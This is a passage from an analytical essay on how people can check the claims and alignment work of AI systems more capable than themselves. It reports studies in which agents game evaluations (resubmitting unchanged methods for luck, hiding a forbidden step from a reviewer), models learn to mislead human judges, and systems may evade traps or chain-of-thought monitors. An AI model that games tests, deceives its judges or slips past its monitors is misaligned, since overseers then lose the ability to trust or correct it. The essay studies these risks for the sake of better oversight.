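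How well people can judge what an agent could achieve depends as much on the area as on the agent. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, rich areas such as human psychology are more likely to have rules that people don't know. When people don't know the rules, they may also be unable to say how much the agent could achieve.

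In Arbital's example, though, nobody explains the sketch or runs the machine. A patient teacher might be able to explain the basic idea in an afternoon, starting from the fact that a closed hand pump gets noticeably warm when someone works it hard. If somebody builds the machine and switches it on, an eleventh-century householder who couldn't judge the sketch can confirm within minutes that the air comes out cold, without learning any physics.

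But running the machine tells her only about the things she thinks to check. Manufacturers started using chemicals called CFCs in cooling systems around 1930. For decades everyone could see that the machines worked and that the chemicals weren't poisoning anyone. In 1974, two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The engineers who had used them understood well how an air conditioner works, and nobody had set out to deceive them.

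Some plans are too dangerous to run even once. If a system proposed to cool the planet by adding something to the upper atmosphere, a mistake could be impossible to undo. A small trial would help only if the plan worked the same way on a small scale, and people would need to understand the plan fairly well to know whether it did. Leike raises a similar problem about code that might break out of its test environment. People have to review such code before they run it, and he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

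People who can't run a plan can still ask for predictions. The sketch's author could tell the householder, for example, that a pump will grow warm and that a certain liquid will boil in her hand. Each surprising prediction that comes true is evidence that the author knows things she doesn't, but not that the author has told her everything that matters.

### Work with no agreed test

There is at least an obvious way to test an air conditioner, but it is often unclear how to test alignment research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. AI systems have already become quite good at some of these easier-to-evaluate parts.

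In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in smaller models. The problems included deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again.

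The scoring made it hard to cheat by doing well on just one test. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers on a test from 60 to 80 per cent would close half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to narrow this gap on three to five tests at once. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

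For all ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the people, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so companies will find it hard to resist using agents.

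A monitoring system confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. If chance typically moves a score by two points, the best of 20 runs will be nearly four points above the method's average. In other cases, the agent copied the format of a test into its training data or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem. The true rate could be higher, since 2.4 per cent includes only the cases that another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 recognised.

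In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging if weaker systems are to help align stronger ones, but the gap in ability was tiny, at 156 against 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

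The researchers chose these ten problems because good tests for them already existed. The set excludes harder tasks, such as scalable oversight itself, where a human judge might miss an agent's mistakes. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks, so training a system to win approval isn't enough. They see two ways forward. One is to train on easier tasks and rely on the system to do equally well on the hard ones, which requires people to predict how its behaviour will carry over because they can't measure it. The other is to improve the supervision, for example by splitting a hard task into parts that people can judge.

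They also warn that people may combine results incorrectly. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is honest, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same faulty test of honesty, the chance is still 10 per cent. Copies of a single AI model seem especially likely to share a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach.

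### What a system itself knows or wants

A test of honesty has to compare what a model says with what it knows, and nobody has a reliable way to find out what a model knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video still appears to show the diamond. The predictor may well represent the theft in its internal activity, since it has to work out what happens in the vault, but people watching the video can't tell that the diamond is gone.

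They therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator finds out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

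Suppose people train the reporter on 1,000 cases in which they know where the diamond is. The translator and the simulator both get full marks, so the training gives no reason to prefer the translator. If thieves had fooled the trainers in ten of those cases, the trainers would mark the translator wrong in all ten, and it would score 990 while the simulator scored 1,000.

More cameras and better-informed trainers would help, because people would make fewer mistakes. But the simulator could learn to predict what those better-informed people would believe, and it would still be wrong about any theft that fooled them. Christiano and his co-authors also considered favouring the simpler of two reporters, in the hope that simulating a whole human is more complicated than translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. But simulation might still be simpler, especially if the predictor uses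 concepts very different from human ones, which could be harder to translate.

They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that ordinary training produces simulators. Leike reports mildly reassuring evidence from early language models. His team at OpenAI measured how often a model could recognise a flaw in its own answer but did not mention it when asked to criticise the answer. The gap was surprisingly small, although it didn't shrink as the models grew. Those models were far weaker than people, who could usually find the flaws themselves. The experiments on Claude's line breaks are less reassuring, since the model's statements about line length didn't match what it did.

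Questions about what a system wants have the same structure. A system would say "I want to help you" if it wanted to help, but also if it had only learned what people like to hear. Yudkowsky adds that watching its behaviour doesn't resolve the question, because a system that understands its situation can choose to behave in ways that mislead people. Researchers can set traps, such as a fake chance to steal money when the system thinks nobody is watching. They learn something important if the system falls for the trap, but a system that avoids it may be trustworthy or may have recognised the trap.

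### Checkers who can be led astray

A human judge may lack the knowledge to check a claim, and there is good evidence that AI systems can also make judges worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied the usual method of training a model on human approval. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the questions and 18.3 per cent on the programs. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, but convincing answers earned approval whether or not they were right, so it learned to be convincing. The models were weak by today's standards and the judges had little time, but people overseeing a superintelligence would probably be short of time too.

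*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text message with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Among volunteers who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for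 charity, by the researchers' measure.

These proposals have no correct answers, so the study doesn't show that AI systems made anyone's judgement less accurate. The volunteers also weren't trying to check technical claims. AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

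The human debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, whereas the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI systems' advantage therefore seems to come from length and speed, and an overseer could reduce it by insisting on short, slow answers. She would lose some true information, but she could ask for more.

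Another common safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, though this can't reveal a plan that the model never writes down. Chen and colleagues' monitor read the chain of thought, and some of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described its repeated submissions as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning that reading the working had become a less reliable way to find out what a model was doing.

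A persuasive system could make a judge's acceptance of a claim a less reliable sign that the claim is true. Suppose half of the claims that reach her are true, and she accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Then 90 per cent of the claims she accepts will be true. If persuasion makes her accept 60 per cent of the false claims, only 60 per cent of the claims she accepts will be true. The last two rows of the table cover the case where only one claim in ten is true, which is more realistic for bold new theories.

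| True claims among 1,000 | False claims she accepts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 500 | 60% | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 90 | 540 | 14% |

The judge would not notice any of this, because she would be just as confident or more so. The 60 per cent figure is an assumption. It would require a much larger effect than the one Wen and colleagues found, but that effect was unintended.

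Adding a second judge is only a limited safeguard. If half of all claims are true, the judges err independently and both must accept a claim, then about 99 per cent of the claims that two steady judges accept are true, but only 69 per cent of those that two persuaded judges accept. The persuaded judges' errors probably wouldn't be independent either, because the same argument would have persuaded them both.

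### What an overseer can reasonably demand

How reliable a check needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If 90 per cent of the claims a judge accepts are correct, her acceptances do more good than harm on average as long as the harm from a wrong one is less than nine times the benefit of a right one. At 60 per cent, the harm must be less than one and a half times the benefit. An accuracy of 60 per cent may be enough for choosing which papers to read, but it is not enough for deciding to release a new organism.

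An overseer can also measure how easily she is fooled. She could ask a colleague to mix 50 false claims, each with a persuasive defence, into the system's claims. She will accept about five of them if her judgment is still sound, but about 30 if the system's style of argument has swayed her. A superintelligence's own false claims would presumably be more convincing than her colleague's, so the share she accepts is a minimum for her error rate on them.

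Beyond that, what she can demand depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | What to demand | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A formal proof of a statement that people agreed on beforehand | The statement doesn't say what people meant |
| A drug or a machine | Trials that the system neither designs nor runs, starting small | Rare, late or unexpected harm |
| A plan that people can't test as a whole | Steps that people can undo, with a prediction for each that would fail if the plan were bad | The danger comes only at the last step |
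| Research with no agreed test | Results on tests the system never saw, a full record of failed attempts, and reviewers who use different methods | All the tests miss the same thing |
| What the system knows or wants | Evidence that doesn't depend on its word, such as its internal activity | The tools misread it, or it has learned to get past them |

The demands in the first two rows are ordinary good practice, and people should insist on them even when the system seems trustworthy. The third demand will sometimes rule out a plan that would have worked. An eleventh-century town that refused every device it couldn't understand or try out would have gone without a way to keep cool in summer, but it would also have avoided many swindlers.

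In alignment research, people could reasonably use AI systems heavily on problems like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, and treat the systems' output on anything beyond those as ideas to test. Leike's original proposal includes a similar rule, that people have to mistrust what the system produces and discard it if they can't evaluate it rigorously. The main difficulty will be following this rule when a competitor doesn't.

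Nobody can yet meet the demand in the last row when the system is much more capable than people. Until someone can, an overseer is better off limiting what the system can do than relying on its statements about itself. She can keep it off the internet, give it narrow tasks and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. Leike recommends some of the same precautions, but concedes that they wouldn't hold a very intelligent system that tried to get out.
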